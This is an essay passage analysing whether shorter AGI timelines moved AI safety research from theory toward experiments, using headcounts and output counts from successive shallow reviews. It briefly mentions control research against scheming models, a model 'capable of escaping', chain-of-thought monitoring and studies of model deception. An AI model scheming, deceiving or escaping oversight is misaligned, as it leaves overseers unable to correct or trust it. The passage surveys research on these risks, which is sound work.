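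### Comparing one year with another

The share of theory in 2025 is less informative because earlier editions used different categories. The 2024 edition had separate headings for understanding models and controlling them, while the 2025 edition divides methods by whether they look inside the model. Arb Research also added sections on training data, written specifications of how models should behave, and systems of many AIs. The same kind of work could therefore be counted as theory in one edition and under another heading in the next.

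The reviews' estimates of staff numbers could also be compared, but they are very rough. For iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model's behaviour by training it on better outputs, the estimates were about 1,000 people in 2023, "1000+" in 2024 and more than 500 in 2025. These figures are compatible with growth, decline or no change. The 2025 edition's website estimates that between 2 and 20 people work on using weaker models to supervise stronger ones, so that group could have grown tenfold and still be within the estimated range.

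The estimated number of people working on evaluations rose from about 60 in 2023 to more than 100 in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024). The 2023 estimates for all the theory agendas add up to only about 70 people, some of whom studied cooperation between AI systems. Theory was therefore already a small part of the field a year after ChatGPT appeared. Either the main shift away from theory happened before the first review, or there had never been many theorists.

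A 2022 overview from before ChatGPT can help to decide between these. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* gives headcounts for each group, including four to six people who had started that spring to study how values form in humans and in systems trained by reinforcement learning. This was shard theory, the idea that an agent's values are a collection of separate influences on its behaviour. The 2024 review lists one to ten people working on its descendants and describes the agenda as "more of an empirical ML agenda" than before. The number of people may hardly have changed, but the kind of work did, and headcounts by agenda don't show that.

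The reviews also leave out people who moved into policy, such as someone who gave up a theory because AI seemed too close and went to work on regulation. The 2024 edition notes that MIRI had become a policy organisation, and that 80,000 Hours had made governance research its top recommended career after four years of ranking technical safety first. If timelines led many people to move into policy, the reviews would miss the largest effect.

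### How newcomers change the mix

The mix of research can change even if every researcher stays on the same project. If the field grew by 20% a year from the end of 2022 to the end of 2025 and nobody left, 42% of its researchers at the end of that period were newcomers. If 15% of researchers worked on theory at the end of 2022, all of them continued to do so, and no newcomers joined them, theory's share would have fallen below 9% by the end of 2025.

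Newcomers might have chosen near-term projects because they expected AI soon, so timelines may still have had an effect. But a falling share of theory is poor evidence that established researchers reconsidered their plans. New researchers also tend to work on whatever their supervisors and employers are doing, and may never have compared a six-year theory project with a one-year study.

Some of the newcomers may not think of themselves as part of the AI safety community. According to the 2024 review, parts of AI safety had become mainstream, which made it hard to find everyone working on them. For the 2025 edition, the reviewers searched arXiv, the main site for machine learning preprints, for every paper whose title or abstract mentioned AI alignment, AI safety or steerability. This wider search would have brought in more academics who study language models for ordinary scientific reasons,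 which would have raised the count of near-term work.

### Five explanations and what each predicts

Several things happened to the field at about the same time, and each would leave a different pattern.

| Cause | Pattern it predicts |
|---|---|
| Shorter timelines | People with the shortest timelines change most, and some return to slow projects when forecasts lengthen |
| Better language models to study | New topics appear soon after new kinds of model, whatever happens to forecasts |
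| Hiring by companies and governments | Work grows where employers recruit, while independent researchers change less |
| The collapse of FTX | Groups that depend on grants shrink in 2023, on fast and slow projects alike |
| Agendas that stalled | Particular topics shrink, including some near-term ones |

The counts best support the explanation that models improved. According to *How hard a problem is alignment*, most people in the field had not started thinking specifically about aligning language models by mid-2022. They could hardly have run experiments on how such models deceive people before they had models capable of deception.

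Chain-of-thought monitoring is a good example. The review's 2024 edition listed Anthropic's agenda for overseeing a model through its written reasoning among the agendas with no public output that year. Reasoning models arrived in September 2024, and the 2025 edition lists 17 outputs on monitoring chains of thought. The idea already existed, but researchers now had models that did much of their work in readable text. Someone who expected AGI in 2045 would have had almost as much reason to find this interesting as someone who expected it in 2027.

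Hiring explains part of the growth in evaluations. Britain and the United States set up government institutes to test AI models, and the 2024 review estimates that each employed 10 to 50 people. If both were near the top of that range, they could account for all of the increase in evaluation staff since 2023. Timelines may still have mattered through employers' forecasts rather than researchers' own, because ministers and company leaders who expect powerful AI soon have more reason to pay for tests.

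The same applies to grants. For 2023 and 2024, the review lists publicly announced funding of $10.3 million for FAR AI, which does experimental work on robustness and other topics, and $4.9 million for Apollo Research. It lists $1.7 million for ARC's theoretical work and $60,000 for Alex Altair's two-person group in agent foundations. A young researcher could move towards experiments because more salaries were available there, without having any view about when AI will arrive. These figures exclude any funding that wasn't announced, and experiments need more equipment than theory does.

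FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders were giving large sums to AI safety, went bankrupt in November 2022. Its charitable fund closed, and some researchers lost money they had been counting on. The series of reviews starts a year later, so it can't show which groups shrank. The loss would have hurt people who relied on grants but not teams inside companies, which could have raised the share of near-term research even if nobody had changed their mind.

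Some agendas ended for reasons specific to them. The 2024 review lists MIRI's agent foundations team as inactive, though it notes that some former members still work on alignment elsewhere. It also lists the Future of Humanity Institute, which closed after years of administrative trouble with its university. Neither closure shows that individual theorists came to prefer faster projects.

Researchers seem to take a while to leave a topic after disappointing results. Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from sparse autoencoders during 2025, but sparse coding still had 44 outputs in that year's review, more than any other agenda except attempts to break models' safeguards. Pragmatic interpretability had three, though practical interpretability also appears under other names, such as lie detection, which had 11. Many of the 44 papers must have been under way before the team explained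 its change of approach, so the effect would be clearer in the following year's output.

### Why control became more popular

Research on control, meaning safeguards against scheming models, has grown. This could be a response to short timelines, since control offers protection if powerful AI arrives before anyone has solved alignment. The 2023 review noted a turn towards control, the 2024 review described that turn as continuing, and the 2025 edition lists 22 outputs on control.

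Two readers of the 2024 review disagreed about why people were working on AI control. One thought people were giving up on aligning AI with human values and that control would fail against anything smarter than its supervisors. The other saw control as an additional safety margin that would give people a chance to catch a model only just capable of escaping and let them use more capable models to speed up alignment research.

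The popularity of control research could reflect growing pessimism about alignment as much as shorter timelines. A researcher who thinks alignment is extremely hard has a reason to work on control even if AI is 20 years away. One who thinks alignment is easy may see little need for control, even if AI arrives next year.

AE Studio, a design consultancy that pays for its own alignment research, is a clearer case. The 2024 review describes its approach as trying many fast, high-variance ideas "that could bear fruit even if timelines are short". The 2025 description focuses on finding neglected ideas that make models both safer and more capable, and does not mention timelines. The reviewers write these summaries and sometimes have to guess at a group's reasoning, so the change in wording may mean nothing.

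### What happened when forecasts lengthened

For most of the period since 2022, forecasts shortened because models improved, so both explanations predict a move towards experiments on language models. In 2025, models kept improving, but Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for AGI each moved to a date about three years later. If timelines were the main cause, some researchers should then have gone back to slower projects, whereas experiments should have continued to spread if the main cause was better models.

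The 2025 counts fit the second prediction better. Researchers opened new experimental topics, including emergent misalignment and inoculation prompting, with no visible return to theory. But without a comparable figure for 2024, nobody can tell from the reviews whether theory's share rose or fell.

The test is also weaker than it looks. Papers published by November 2025 often came from projects that began before the forecasts lengthened. The forecasts shortened again in April 2026, so a researcher who reacted in the autumn of 2025 would have had only a few months to act on the longer ones. Many people in the field may not have followed these two forecasters at all.

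Even researchers who followed the forecasts had little reason to change projects. On Lifland's forecasts, the change left the break-even multiple for a five-year project almost the same. On Kokotajlo's, it would have reversed the choice only for someone whose slow project was worth between 1.8 and 3 times as much as a quick one. The field might therefore have looked much the same in 2025 whether everyone or nobody responded sensibly to timelines.

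### What would settle the question

If timelines influenced researchers' choices, people with shorter timelines should have changed direction more, which the other causes would not predict. The reviews provide no evidence either way, because they count publications and do not record what researchers believe about timelines or why they chose their projects.

A survey could show whether researchers change projects when their timelines change if it asked the same people about both at least twice. AE Studio surveyed alignment researchers in 2024, but a single round of answers cannot show who changed direction afterwards. The mix of projects at MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, would be a good guide to what newcomers work on. But the mix would also depend on which mentors took part, so a study would also need to ask applicants what they had wanted to do.

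The survey would have to be large. Suppose that over two years 40% of researchers with short timelines moved to faster projects, compared with 25% of those with long timelines. The survey would need about 150 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Organisations focused on AI safety had roughly 600 technical staff in 2025, so about half of them would have to answer both times.

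A survey would also need to record researchers' timelines before they chose a project. Someone who takes a job at an AI company and watches models improve every week may come to expect AGI sooner. If the survey asked about timelines only after the move, it would find that people on near-term projects had shorter timelines, even if the job had changed their forecasts and the forecasts had not influenced their choice of project.
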